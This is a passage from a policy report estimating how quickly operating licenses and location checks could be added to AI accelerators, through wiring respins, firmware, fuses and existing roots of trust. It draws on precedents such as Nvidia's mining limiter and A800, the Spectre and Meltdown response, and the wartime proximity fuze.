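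There seems to be no public count of the spare cells on an accelerator, so this estimate assumes they contain one in every 1,000 transistors. An H100 would then have 80 million spare transistors. At 40,000 per block, that is enough for 2,000 of the 10,000 blocks in a full array. But spare cells are scattered so that some will be near any fault. To collect enough for even one block, engineers would have to draw on an area about 1,000 times as large as a compact block, with wires some 30 times as long. They would also need the right mix of cells, including at least 128 one-bit stores for the random number alone.

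Long wires might be tolerable in the signature checker, which could run slowly because a license lasts a day. They would be a bigger problem where the block connects to the essential logic, which the chip uses constantly. A scattered block also loses one of Petrie's protections, which is to put the security transistors right beside the ones they control so that tampering risks breaking the chip.

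In any case, a single block would not give the protection of Petrie's design, which is hard to attack because someone has to disable most of its thousands of blocks without damaging the chip. With one block, an attacker would have to disable only that block on each chip.

Space is less of an obstacle before tape-out, because the gaps in a layout could well add up to more than the 0.5 percent of the chip that a full array needs. But engineers would have to connect every block to something essential and add a path for random numbers to leave the chip and licenses to come back. Petrie warns that thousands of blocks could complicate physical design and would take substantial work by the accelerator's designers. Software for large functional ECOs is also still at an early stage. *Graph-Based ECO and Patch Generation for High-Level Synthesis* (2026) tested changes as large as structural rewrites,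 but only on seven designs with fewer than 1,000 operations each.

### What new wiring can do

A metal-only change is better suited to correcting a verification feature than to creating one. It can alter a connection, as Intel did with Cougar Point. If an accelerator had an operation counter that firmware could reset, new wiring might disconnect the reset. A metal-only change can also replace fixed values, as Raspberry Pi did with its startup program, or connect a block that designers left dormant.

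A metal-layer respin can't add secure memory, because the cells that store keys need their own structures in the lower layers. Some of Petrie's alternative blocks rely on such memory, including one that stores 10,000 secret bits to avoid using cryptography. Sensors that detect voltage tampering usually need specially designed circuits, which ordinary spare gates can't replace. A new security processor would need memory for its programs and far more logic than a patch can supply.

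### Why a small edit needs so much checking

When Intel corrected Cougar Point, it told customers to expect little retesting because the chip's functions had not changed. An edit to a verification feature deliberately changes a function, and engineers have to show that an attacker cannot exploit the result. Software can confirm that the new layout matches the edited logic, but a match doesn't show that the logic is secure. One new connection might let firmware reach a register that earlier tests had found unreachable, so engineers have to repeat those tests even for blocks they did not edit.

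Late changes can also introduce new faults. The Cougar Point flaw first appeared in a later revision of the chip, the only one that Intel sold. Petrie recommends auditing the final layout to check that no path through the chip bypasses the security blocks. Rerouting the wires would mean repeating at least part of that audit.

Repeating part of design verification can easily take longer than the factory work that a metal-only respin avoids. If verification originally took a year and engineers had to repeat a quarter of it, they would need three months, about twice the six weeks saved by keeping the transistors.

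### Leaving room in advance

A late wiring change is better used to activate something already on the chip. Nvidia could include dormant security blocks in its next architecture and check them both dormant and active before tape-out. If states reached an agreement, a metal-only respin could connect the blocks. If designers had put the public key in the wiring layers, the respin could also set that key, which would give states more time to decide who should hold the private key.

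Nearly every chip project now needs a respin anyway, so activating the dormant blocks in that respin might add little factory time. Including the blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of the chip's area, and engineers would have to design and check them even though they might never be used. But the factory can add new wiring only to wafers it hasn't finished. In chips already sold, the blocks would stay dormant unless designers had also provided a way to switch them on through firmware or fuses.

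## Features added without new silicon: firmware, fuses and existing roots of trust

Unlike new wiring, which can only go onto unfinished wafers, new firmware can go onto accelerators already running in data centers. Nvidia's recent chips contain most of the parts needed for a location check or an operating license, so a crash program could probably have either working within months. Enforcing either feature on an unwilling owner would be much harder, not least because the owner can refuse the update.

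### Security hardware that accelerators already have

Secure boot is a startup check that accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer. In one version of Nvidia's H100, a separate security device makes this check before the GPU can start, according to the Nvidia product brief quoted in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024).

Old firmware also carries a valid signature, so an owner could escape a new restriction by reinstalling an earlier version. Rollback protection prevents this by having the chip store the lowest version number it will accept, which can only go up. The number can be stored in fuses, tiny links that a pulse of current changes permanently. A chip that has used four fuses accepts only version 4 or later. Manufacturers also use fuses to switch off faulty or unwanted parts after testing, which lets them sell one die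 design as several products.

Recent accelerators also have their own private keys, certified by the manufacturer, which they use to sign attestations. Nvidia uses these signatures in Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring data center GPUs. A program on the host server requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings, which the GPU signs. An Nvidia server then compares them with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or fail.

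Confidential computing combines these parts to protect a customer's work from whoever operates the machine. The customer checks the attestation before sending encrypted data, which only the attested processors should be able to read. Petrie and Aarne describe two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are adapting confidential computing to produce signed records of how a developer trained a model. An auditor with the full logs could check them against the signatures. But the records don't limit what the chip does, because the developer can still run other software outside the protected environment. In April 2025, Nvidia's version of confidential computing was in early access and worked only within a single server, which is far too small for training a leading model.

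The H100's performance counters record arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power use and traffic to other chips, according to Ansari. Nvidia reportedly also puts 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors on each GPU, and the one that communicates with the server's driver has full access to the rest of the chip. New firmware on these processors could in principle read the counters and disable the chip.

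### How firmware could enforce a license

Petrie set out to design the simplest operating license that existing chips might support. It would work like this:

1. The manufacturer writes and signs firmware that contains the license check and the regulator's public key.
2. The owner installs the firmware and raises the chip's minimum version number, so that older firmware no longer runs. The chip signs an attestation of the new minimum.
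3. The regulator issues a license, which is a small signed file containing the chip's identity, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles.
4. When the chip starts, it checks the regulator's signature and the chip identity, and checks that the license number is higher than any it has used before.
5. The chip permanently records the license number and adds the allowance to a meter.
6. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops computing until it has another license.

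Petrie's example license allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, or about a week of continuous use at 1.7 billion cycles a second. He chose clock cycles because every accelerator can count them and the aim is only to turn chips on or off. An inspector could not use the meter to find out what a chip had computed.

Petrie roughly estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, with deployment within a year in the best case. He did not have the chips' internal designs, which he says makes the work hard to estimate. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of one to three years for the same kind of license may therefore be safer for planning.

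One practical difficulty is recording used licenses where the chip's owner can't rewrite the record. Otherwise, the owner can restore an old copy and use the same license again. Fuses avoid this, but Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and one license per fuse, a chip that runs for five years needs licenses lasting at least 18 days each. The chip also loses any unused allowance when it powers off, so every restart uses up a fuse. A chip that restarted once a week would use up 100 fuses in less than two years.

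The chip can instead generate a random number at startup and wait for the regulator to sign it, as in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. The chip then needs no record of past licenses, but a data center that lost contact with the regulator could not restart its machines. This method also prevents owners from stockpiling licenses for chips that are switched off. With prewritten licenses, Petrie suggests that before issuing more, the regulator ask for an attestation that the owner has used the old ones.

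Releasing firmware in a hurry creates a more serious problem. If the first version has a flaw that lets the owner skip the license check, the manufacturer can correct it in days and raise the minimum version number, but the new minimum takes effect only on chips whose owners install the update. An owner who wants to cheat can keep the flawed version, which still has a valid signature. The regulator can't stop this by refusing to issue more licenses, because the chip now runs without them. A crash program would therefore have to do most of its security testing before the first release.

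Chips already in use present the same difficulty before any license exists, because they will keep running their current firmware until someone replaces it. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition for keeping a warranty or buying more chips. Those measures might work on a cloud company that needs next year's accelerators, but they would not work on a smuggler, who has no warranty to lose. They might also fail with a state that already has enough chips. New chips are easier because the factory can load the firmware and set the minimum version before shipping them.

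### How firmware could check a location

A location check requires less new code than a license because it doesn't have to stop the chip from working. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method, in which a trusted "landmark server" times the chip's signed reply. On current accelerators, the host computer would pass the server's random number to the chip, which would include it in an attestation.

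Suppose an exporter has declared that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, where there is a landmark server. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is more than 1,800 kilometers away, and light needs 12 milliseconds to travel that far and back. If the chip replies to the server in less than 12 milliseconds, it is not in China, as long as nobody has copied its key.

The 12 milliseconds also have to cover the time the computer takes to pass on the message and the chip takes to sign it. If those steps took 10 milliseconds, only 2 would be left for the journey, enough for about 200 kilometers of optical fiber each way. The verifier would need a server within that distance. The verifier could instead subtract the usual signing time, but then an attacker who made the chip sign faster could place the chip farther away than the result suggests.

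Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country, which is what export controls require. An agreement that allowed training in one building but not in another across town would also need cameras or inspectors.

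Because the chip can already sign attestations, most of the remaining work on a location check is software for the host computer and the landmark servers. Transformer reports that developers have already demonstrated the method on H100s. This is the strongest reason to think a crash program could have a location check running in months.

### How fast Nvidia has changed products under pressure

In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many gaming GPUs that other customers had trouble finding them. On February 18, Nvidia announced that its RTX 3060, which went on sale a week later, would detect the calculations used to mine Ethereum and run them at about half speed. Nvidia said the chip, its firmware and its driver authenticated one another to keep the limit in place. But in March, Nvidia published a test driver that contained internal development code and removed the limit in some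 configurations.

Nvidia added the limiter to newly made versions of other cards that May. By August, a mining program could reach about 70 percent of full speed on them, and in May 2022 another program reached 100 percent. Neither program required users to alter the hardware. The miners had a strong financial motive but far fewer resources than a state, and they defeated the limiter completely within about 15 months.

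Petrie thinks a license would be simpler than the mining limiter because it doesn't have to recognize what kind of work the chip is doing. Miners could experiment with small changes to their programs until the chip no longer recognized them as mining. A treaty feature that allowed ordinary use of a model but blocked training would have the same weakness, while a license that stops every calculation would not.

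Nvidia made a simpler change to produce the A800, a version of the A100 with slower links to other chips. On August 26, 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell A100 and H100 accelerators to China. Rules published on October 7 restricted chips that combined high computing performance with links of at least 600 gigabytes a second. In early November, Nvidia confirmed that it was selling the A800, whose links ran at 400 gigabytes a second. It said production had started in the third quarter, so the change took at most the roughly ten weeks between the government's notice and the public announcement.

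Nvidia could move this fast because it was slowing links the A100 already had. It said that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit, which would be consistent with fuses, but it did not publish the method. There seems to be no public report of anyone restoring the full speed. The rule was less successful than the hardware because Chinese developers could still train leading models on chips with slower links. DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a similarly restricted version of the H100. The United States dropped the link-speed test in October 2023 and restricted both products. A crash program could make the same mistake if it put a limit into fuses before anyone had worked out which limit would matter.

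Nvidia's location software is the closest precedent for a verification feature. In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described a feature that Nvidia had demonstrated privately in the preceding months. The feature used a chip's confidential computing functions and estimated the chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). General release came about five months after the first reports, without any emergency powers, but followed an unknown period of earlier development.

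It is unclear how much of the location check is in the released product. Nvidia's technical description covers attestation in detail and says that customers can group machines by location, but does not mention measuring delays. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out accelerators) outside the United States to use the service. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes Nvidia as saying that customers can use the service to "verify the identity and location of their products" in US government audits. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start or how it would check locations.

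The service covered more than 100,000 GPUs by then. An Nvidia spokesperson had referred to "tens of millions of GPUs in service in approved countries," so the service probably covered 1 percent of them or less. Participation had been voluntary for most customers, and Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, points out that a smuggler can opt out. Even before the November announcement, Nvidia had reportedly begun using its commercial leverage to get companies to enroll. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to enroll to become official partners, which brings preferred access to scarce chips.

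Nobody appears to have publicly tested the service against an owner trying to fake a location. A separate discovery suggests that companies holding export-restricted chips would be missing from it. Lava, an Israeli security firm, found 32 export-restricted B300 accelerators in the network of the state-owned company China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Lava identified them through another Nvidia monitoring tool, which can sometimes be reached from outside a data center, but could not tell where the chips physically were.

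### How much time an existing root of trust saves

All three changes used security parts that Nvidia had designed years earlier. Two open-source projects show roughly how long such parts take to develop from scratch.

Google and the nonprofit engineering company lowRISC announced OpenTitan, an open design for a root of trust, in November 2019. The project's partners announced the first commercial chip in February 2024, a little over four years later, and Google reported the start of volume fabrication in early 2025. Development took longer than these intervals, which leave out any work before the 2019 announcement.

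AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra, a block that companies build into their own processors, in October 2022. They released version 1.0 of the design about 18 months later, in spring 2024. Reusing some of OpenTitan's circuits probably saved time. But finished chips come much later than a finished design. AMD planned its first products with Caliptra for 2026, more than three years after the announcement.

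Neither project was an emergency, and both had to satisfy several companies, so a crash program might be faster. Still, using the root of trust already on an accelerator avoids perhaps three to five years of work. Putting Caliptra into a new accelerator saves much of the design time, but the program still has to wait for a new chip.

### What reuse does not save

OpenTitan's engineers spent part of those years making a design that outsiders could inspect. Nvidia's root of trust is proprietary. The program that collects data for Fleet Intelligence is open source, but it passes along signatures from firmware and circuits that outsiders cannot check in the same way. A rival state could therefore read all of the program's code and still not know whether the chip's reports were accurate.

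China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over possible backdoors in the H20, an accelerator made for the Chinese market, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*. Nvidia denied that there were any, and in its first announcement of the monitoring service it repeated that its GPUs have no tracking hardware or kill switches. A firmware license would work much like a kill switch, so Nvidia would have to withdraw that assurance if it added such a license.

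Governments could reduce the distrust by letting experts from both sides read the firmware's source code, build it themselves and compare the result with the version Nvidia signs. But the experts would still have to trust the underlying circuits or take apart a sample of chips to examine them.

Nvidia also has too much control over verification for a treaty between rivals. It signs the firmware, issues the chips' certificates and runs the server that checks attestations. Petrie suggests that licenses could require signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. That would protect the licenses, but Nvidia, under orders from its government, or someone who stole its key could still sign firmware that doesn't require a license. Chips already sold normally have the manufacturer's public key fixed in hardware, so an update can't transfer signing authority to a group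 of states.

The parts also vary from chip to chip. Fleet Intelligence supports attestation on Blackwell and Vera Rubin but not on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. That may be a limit of the service more than of the chip, since the location demonstration used H100s. Nvidia was also studying options for Hopper and the older Ampere chips in December 2025. Petrie found little public documentation on security in AI chips generally, so a crash program would have to start by asking Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese manufacturers what their accelerators contain. Any chip without secure boot, or without a protected key, would need an added device or an inspector.

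Manufacturers also did not design these protections to stop an owner with a laboratory. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which someone installs altered firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage as it checks the firmware's signature. On a chip without suitable defenses, the altered firmware can pass the check. Petrie thinks such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* similarly argues that a large smuggling operation would have to fake location checks thousands of times.

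That is a good argument about smugglers, but it depends on how long each attack takes. If a technician needed one hour per chip, unlocking 10,000 chips would take about five person-years, which a state could easily afford. If each chip took a week and half of them were destroyed, the state might prefer to build its own accelerators. No published test on a current accelerator shows which is closer to the truth, but a crash program could find out fairly cheaply by giving several red teams a few hundred chips.

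Petrie responds to these weaknesses by treating firmware as a first stage. Licenses for a later, more secure chip could use the same file format and application process, so governments could set up the regulator, its keys and its servers while engineers worked on the new hardware. Before the license is built into silicon, governments could also learn how often false alarms shut down law-abiding data centers.

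## The emergency response to Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, hardware flaws in most computer processors then in use. A modern processor saves time by predicting which instructions a program will need next and running them early, a technique called speculative execution. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces that a hostile program could use to infer another program's data. The flaws had been present in most computers for nearly 20 years, according to Treynor Sloss (2018) in *Protecting our Google Cloud customers from new vulnerabilities without impacting performance*.

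The response to Spectre and Meltdown is the closest precedent for a rushed security update to chips already in service. Companies had software protections ready about seven months after the first private report. Corrected processors took more than a year, and researchers were still finding related flaws in 2025.

### From private report to corrected processors

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, found two variants of Spectre and reported them to Intel, AMD and Arm on June 1, 2017 (Horn, 2018). It reported Meltdown within the next eight weeks. Intel (2018) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that it had confirmed the flaws by July.

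Project Zero normally waits 90 days after reporting a flaw to companies before publishing it, and that period would have ended in August. It extended the deadline to January 9, 2018, 222 days after the first report. The news came out six days early because outsiders noticed that operating-system developers were preparing patches for what looked like a serious processor flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*.

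| Date | Event | Time since first report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 1, 2017 | Project Zero reports Spectre | – |
| September 2017 | Google starts protecting its servers against Meltdown and Spectre variant 1 | 3 to 4 months |
| December 2017 | Google's cloud services have protection against Meltdown and both Spectre variants | 6 to 7 months |
| January 3, 2018 | The flaws become public, with operating-system patches ready or close to it | 216 days |
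| January 8, 2018 | Intel's new microcode | 221 days |
| January 22, 2018 | Intel tells customers to stop installing it | 235 days |
| March 15, 2018 | Intel has microcode for all affected products from the past five years | 287 days |
| Second half of 2018 (planned) | First Core processors with hardware changes | 13 to 19 months |
| Fourth quarter of 2018 (planned) | Cascade Lake server processors with hardware changes | 16 to 19 months |

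The last two dates are plans that Fortune (2018) reported in March 2018. Cascade Lake may have reached most customers later, since *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (Behrens, 2022) dates it to 2019, at least 19 months after the first report of the vulnerabilities.

Intel took 287 days to produce working microcode for five years of products, which fits Petrie's best case of deploying a firmware license on AI chips within a year. But Petrie's estimate includes getting the firmware onto the chips, while Intel had only finished writing its fixes by March 15. Intel doesn't make finished computers, so it needed computer makers to test the updates and pass them on. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft also delivered some of them directly to Windows 10 users.

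### Why software came first

Engineers changed the software running on affected computers because they could not rewire processors already in use. For Meltdown, operating systems made most of their own memory inaccessible to the processor while an ordinary program was running. For Spectre variant 1, programmers added protective instructions at vulnerable points in their code.

Spectre variant 2 was harder to fix. Treynor Sloss writes that for several months, disabling the vulnerable processor features seemed to be the only option, and this slowed many applications considerably. Then Paul Turner, a Google engineer, invented Retpoline, a way to rewrite programs so that an attacker could not steer the processor's predictions. Google installed it with almost no loss of speed and shared it with other companies. Hundreds of engineers had been working on the flaws, but this part of the schedule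 depended on one person having a good idea, and it's hard to see how a larger budget could have guaranteed that.

For variant 2, Intel contributed new microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a processor carries out some of a program's more complex instructions. The manufacturer can issue a new signed version, which the computer loads each time it starts. The new microcode gave operating systems extra commands for limiting or clearing the processor's predictions, so computers needed an operating system update as well.

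Microcode can change only what the circuits allow it to control. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023), a survey of defenses, finds that chip designers had rarely intended software to control speculation, which limited what patches could do. Firmware on an accelerator has the same limitation, so it can't count operations that the hardware doesn't let it observe.

### The microcode that made computers restart

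Intel had known about the flaws for seven months when it released the new microcode, but the release still caused some computers to restart unexpectedly. Intel acknowledged the problem on January 11. It first linked the restarts to two older processor families, Broadwell and Haswell. The following week, it found similar behavior on four more, including the newer Skylake and Kaby Lake, according to APH Networks' *Intel*.

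On January 22, Intel said it had found the cause on Broadwell and Haswell. It asked computer makers, cloud companies and users to stop installing the current versions. Dark Reading's *Intel Says to Stop Applying Problematic Spectre, Meltdown Patch* quotes the announcement's warning that these could also cause "other unpredictable system behavior." Intel had already begun sending partners an early correction to test, but it took another seven weeks to finish microcode for all the affected products of the past five years. Redmondmag's *Intel Meltdown Patch Reboot Problems* (2018) noted that users would then have to wait for computer makers to test it.

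In the meantime, people could go back to the old microcode. On January 30, Intel engineer California Sullivan (2018) replaced the January 8 release with the November 2017 version in a software package for Linux devices. This restored stability but removed the protection the newer microcode had added.

A verification feature would make it harder to withdraw a bad update like this, because rollback protection would stop even an honest owner from removing it. If a rushed license made accelerators crash, data centers would have to wait for the manufacturer to sign a newer version. A crash program could reduce the risk by updating a few thousand chips first and waiting some weeks before raising the minimum version number on the rest. The wait would delay enforcement, but this would do much less harm than seven weeks of unreliable data centers, which would damage support for the agreement.

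### What the protections cost

Behrens measured how much the protections slowed eight Intel and AMD processors by running Linux with its default settings and then switching the protections off one by one. On a benchmark that constantly calls the operating system, the protections slowed older Intel processors by more than 30 percent. On three programs that did heavy computation and rarely called the operating system, the difference was usually within half a percent.

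The slowdowns differ so much because most of the protections add work only when the processor crosses a security boundary, such as the one between a program and the operating system. Behrens's largest figure therefore comes from a near-worst case, and it also includes protections against flaws that researchers found after January 2018. An earlier review, *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018), reports that the Meltdown patch at first seemed to cause a large slowdown, but later work found almost none on processors with a feature that makes switching between memory maps faster.

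The slowdown from verification features could vary in a similar way. A chip that checks a license once a day would lose almost no speed, while one that inspects every transfer of data might lose a lot. A rushed feature could also slow chips more in early tests than it would after engineers had time to tune it.

### How corrected hardware came so soon

On an earnings call in January 2018, Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said processors with silicon changes would begin appearing that year, according to CRN's *Intel CEO Krzanich Pledges Hardware Fix Later This Year For Spectre, Meltdown*. The work had presumably started months before the flaws became public. If these processors needed a year between tape-out and large-scale sales, as Nvidia's Rubin did, Intel must have taped them out in the second half of 2017. That would have left it at most seven months to design and check the changes.

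Intel could work this fast because it was changing products already in development. Cascade Lake, for example, was an update of the existing Skylake server design. The fix for Meltdown was also fairly narrow. The processor had to finish checking whether a program was allowed to read protected data before letting instructions use that data. AMD's processors already did this, so engineers knew that a processor could do it and still be fast.

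The first hardware changes covered less than Intel had announced. In March 2018, Krzanich said that Intel would leave Spectre variant 1 to software but had redesigned parts of the processor to protect against variant 2 and Meltdown, as SecurityBrief Asia reported. Cascade Lake solved only Meltdown entirely in silicon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Unveils Cascade Lake, In-Silicon Spectre And Meltdown Mitigations*, and variant 2 still needed help from the operating system. AnandTech's *Intel at Hot Chips 2018* (2018) argued that fixes in firmware might as well be in hardware, since new systems would start with them installed. That is reasonable when the owner wants the fix, but the difference matters greatly when the owner is a state that could replace or bypass the firmware.

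Newer hardware recovered much of the lost speed. On the operating-system benchmark, the slowdown fell from over 30 percent on older Intel processors to under 3 percent on the newest ones Behrens tested. On a web browser benchmark, it stayed between 15 and 25 percent because even the newest processors still relied on software fixes for the flaws involved, including Spectre variant 1.

Intel's schedule suggests that a crash program can get a small change to a chip already in development to customers 13 to 19 months after engineers learn what is needed. It is weaker evidence of how long a new security block would take, because engineers would have to design, connect and test the block from the beginning. Intel was also unusually well prepared, with several suitable products already on the way.

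### Related flaws through 2025

Researchers who now knew where to look found many more flaws of the same kind. The table gives some of the best-known ones.

| Flaw | Public disclosure | Years since first Spectre report | Affected processors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speculative Store Bypass | May 2018 | 1.0 | Intel, AMD and Arm |
| Foreshadow | August 2018 | 1.2 | Intel |
| Microarchitectural Data Sampling | May 2019 | 2.0 | Intel |
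| Load Value Injection | March 2020 | 2.8 | Intel |
| Retbleed | July 2022 | 5.1 | Intel and AMD |
| Downfall | August 2023 | 6.2 | Intel |
| Branch Privilege Injection | May 2025 | 8.0 | Intel |
| VMScape | September 2025 | 8.3 | AMD and some Intel |

Some of these flaws bypassed earlier fixes. In January 2018, Treynor Sloss wrote that Retpoline fully protected against Spectre variant 2. Four and a half years later, Retbleed bypassed it on some processors. Retbleed's discoverers reported that the new patches slowed affected systems by up to 14 percent on AMD and 39 percent on Intel. Branch Privilege Injection later bypassed Intel's hardware protections against variant 2, and Intel responded with more microcode.

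In January 2022, Behrens was cautiously optimistic because companies had either quickly corrected the hardware or found software fixes that slowed the chips very little for the flaws found after the first few months. He added that this outlook depended on the pattern continuing, but Retbleed ended the pattern within the year.

Accelerators rely much less on speculative execution than ordinary processors do, so they may not have these particular flaws. This history is still relevant because Foreshadow, Load Value Injection and Downfall all threatened SGX, a feature of some Intel processors meant to keep data secret even from whoever runs the machine. A verification feature has to keep its signing key secret in much the same way. If its designers overlook a whole class of attack, the program could fix every known flaw by its deadline and still need new firmware, or new chips, for most of the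 following decade.

### How far the precedent applies

The response shows that rival companies can cooperate quickly when their products share a problem, even with almost no help from the US government. According to MeriTalk, none of the seven companies that answered the House committee had told the government's computer emergency team about the flaws before January 3, and only IBM reported contacting the US government at all.

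The response took modest labor by the standards of a government emergency. If "hundreds of engineers" means 200 people working full time for three months, they did about 50 person-years of work, close to the low estimate of 42 for Petrie and Aarne's FlexHEG roadmap. But the companies already had full access to their own designs.

Google's response also shows how quickly a cooperative owner can update a large number of servers already in use. Google says it protected its cloud services without any downtime for customers, partly by moving customers' running software from one server to another. A few large companies run much of the world's AI compute, so those willing to comply could probably install new firmware in months too.

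But these companies were repairing known flaws for owners who wanted the repair, whereas the owner of a chip with a verification feature may want the feature to fail. Behrens could switch off the protections for his measurements because Linux lets anyone who controls the machine do so when it starts. Linux also left a feature called hyperthreading on by default, even on processors where it carried some risk, because turning it off would have slowed them too much. Owners can sensibly make that choice about their own data, but a rival state could not let the owner decide which parts of a verification feature to leave on.

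The companies kept the flaws secret for seven months so that criminals could not use them before patches were ready. Similar secrecy would cause trouble under a treaty. If Nvidia found a way to bypass a license check, it would also want to keep the flaw secret until it had a fix, but other states would be relying on a broken feature without knowing it. They might also suspect that the US government had heard about the flaw first. Telling every government immediately would let any of them cheat until the fix arrived. States would need to agree in advance who is told about a new flaw and when, and what extra inspections would begin while engineers fixed it.

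## Wartime electronics: the proximity fuze and the MIT Radiation Laboratory

The companies that responded to Spectre were changing products they already made. In 1940, the US government started two electronics programs that had no existing product to build on. One developed the proximity fuze, a small radio in the nose of an artillery shell that detonates the shell near its target. The other was the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which developed radar. Both had high priority and ample money, and each had a complete prototype in about 13 months. The fuze took 28 months to reach combat, the laboratory's main gun radar took 39, and neither was in wide use until about four years after the work began.

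### A radio that could survive a gun

In 1940, some antiaircraft shells exploded on contact but rarely hit an airplane. Others had a timer that gunners set by estimating the shell's flight time, and an error of a fraction of a second made the shell explode too far from the airplane. That August, the National Defense Research Committee, which organized civilian research for the military, formed Section T under the physicist Merle Tuve to develop a better fuze.

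The idea of a proximity fuze predated the war. German engineers had started work on it in the early 1930s, according to the Naval Historical Center's *Radio Proximity (VT) Fuzes*, and several countries had issued patents. British scientists had designed a suitable radio circuit, which a mission led by Sir Henry Tizard brought to Washington in September 1940. But the scientists doubted that anyone could build a version during the war that was rugged enough to fire from a gun.

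A fuze with this circuit transmits radio waves continuously. A nearby airplane reflects some of them at a slightly different frequency, because the shell and the airplane are moving relative to each other. The outgoing and returning waves combine to produce a low-frequency beat, which grows stronger as the shell approaches. At about 70 feet, the beat is strong enough to trip an electronic switch and fire the detonator.

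The circuit depended on vacuum tubes, the glass devices that amplified signals before transistors. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) explains that the gun would accelerate the tubes at 20,000 times the force of gravity and spin them about 500 times a second. The whole fuze had to fit into a space the size of a pint milk bottle.

Section T began by testing commercial tubes. In late 1940, researchers dropped them onto concrete and armor plate and found them surprisingly tough, so they turned to the tiny tubes made for hearing aids. In early 1941, they made a gun from gas pipe, set it up in a farmyard and fired tubes straight up in shells, then dug up the shells to see what had broken. *Recollections on the Development of Radio-Controlled Proximity Fuzes* (Porter, 1983) describes measuring the force of a shot by how much it flattened a small copper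 ball.

At the end of April 1941, researchers fired a transmitter from a 37-millimeter gun and heard its signal throughout the flight. By September, 13 months after the program began, they had fired a complete fuze that worked at the end of its trajectory. Invention & Technology's *Deadly Accuracy* reports that only 5 percent of tubes were breaking in test firings by that fall. But each fuze needed at least four tubes, and if tubes broke independently, about 19 percent of four-tube fuzes would lose at least one.

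Complete fuzes also failed in ways that tests of single parts had not revealed. Many exploded too early. Engineers decided the likely cause was a tube with two filaments, whose vibrations produced a signal in the same frequency range as a real target's. They replaced it with a single-filament tube.

### Production at 52 percent

On January 29, 1942, the Navy fired a batch of fuzes over the Potomac River, and 52 percent of them worked. It immediately told the Crosley Corporation, a radio manufacturer, to begin pilot production. Crosley had a head start because the Navy had sent it a letter of intent the previous November, according to NavWeaps, a naval history website. Even so, the Navy did not accept the first fuzes from Crosley's production line until September 1942.

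Porter recalls that the initial goal was for 50 percent of fuzes to work. One of Tuve's rules, which NavWeaps reproduces, was "Shoot at an 80 percent job; we can't afford perfection." Even at the end of the war, only 70 to 80 percent of new fuzes worked properly.

A fuze that failed half the time was still useful because a ship fires many shells. If each fuze has a 52 percent chance of working, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one of five fuzes will work. In 1943, the Navy fired about 9,100 proximity-fuzed shells and 27,200 time-fuzed shells from its 5-inch antiaircraft guns. The proximity-fuzed shells accounted for 51 percent of the hits, which is about three times as many hits per shell as the time-fuzed ones.

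Tuve's team was much less tolerant of failures that could kill the gun's own crew. *APL and the VT Fuze* (1962), a history from the laboratory that took over Section T's work, gives the standard as at most one explosion near the muzzle per million rounds. The clockwork device that delayed arming was the last essential part to be ready, in mid-1942, so the strictest requirement helped set the schedule, even though the radio had seemed the hard part.

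A verification program could accept some failures too. Suppose a seal reveals tampering only half the time, and a state has altered 1 percent of its chips. Inspectors would have to examine about 600 chips at random, instead of 300, to have a 95 percent chance of detecting an altered one. But this works only if the failures are random. If a state discovers how to bypass a license check on one chip, it may be able to do the same to every chip of that model, and making more of them would not help.

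### From the first kill to mass production

In August 1942, the cruiser USS Cleveland tested the fuze against radio-controlled aircraft in Chesapeake Bay and quickly shot them all down. In October, factories made about 500 fuzes a day. By mid-November, the Navy had 5,000 fuzed shells ready to send to the Pacific. The cruiser USS Helena used them there to shoot down a Japanese dive-bomber on January 5, 1943, 28 months after Section T started and 16 months after the first complete fuze worked.

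Mass production took longer. *APL and the VT Fuze* gives about 1.3 million fuzes by the end of 1943, although Howeth gives almost 2 million. Factories made another 8.3 million in 1944, and the total reached 22 million by August 14, 1945. Factories therefore made more than half of the fuzes in the last seven and a half months, more than four years into the program. The price fell from $732 each in 1942 to $18 in 1945, and the Navy spent about $1 billion on fuzes in total.

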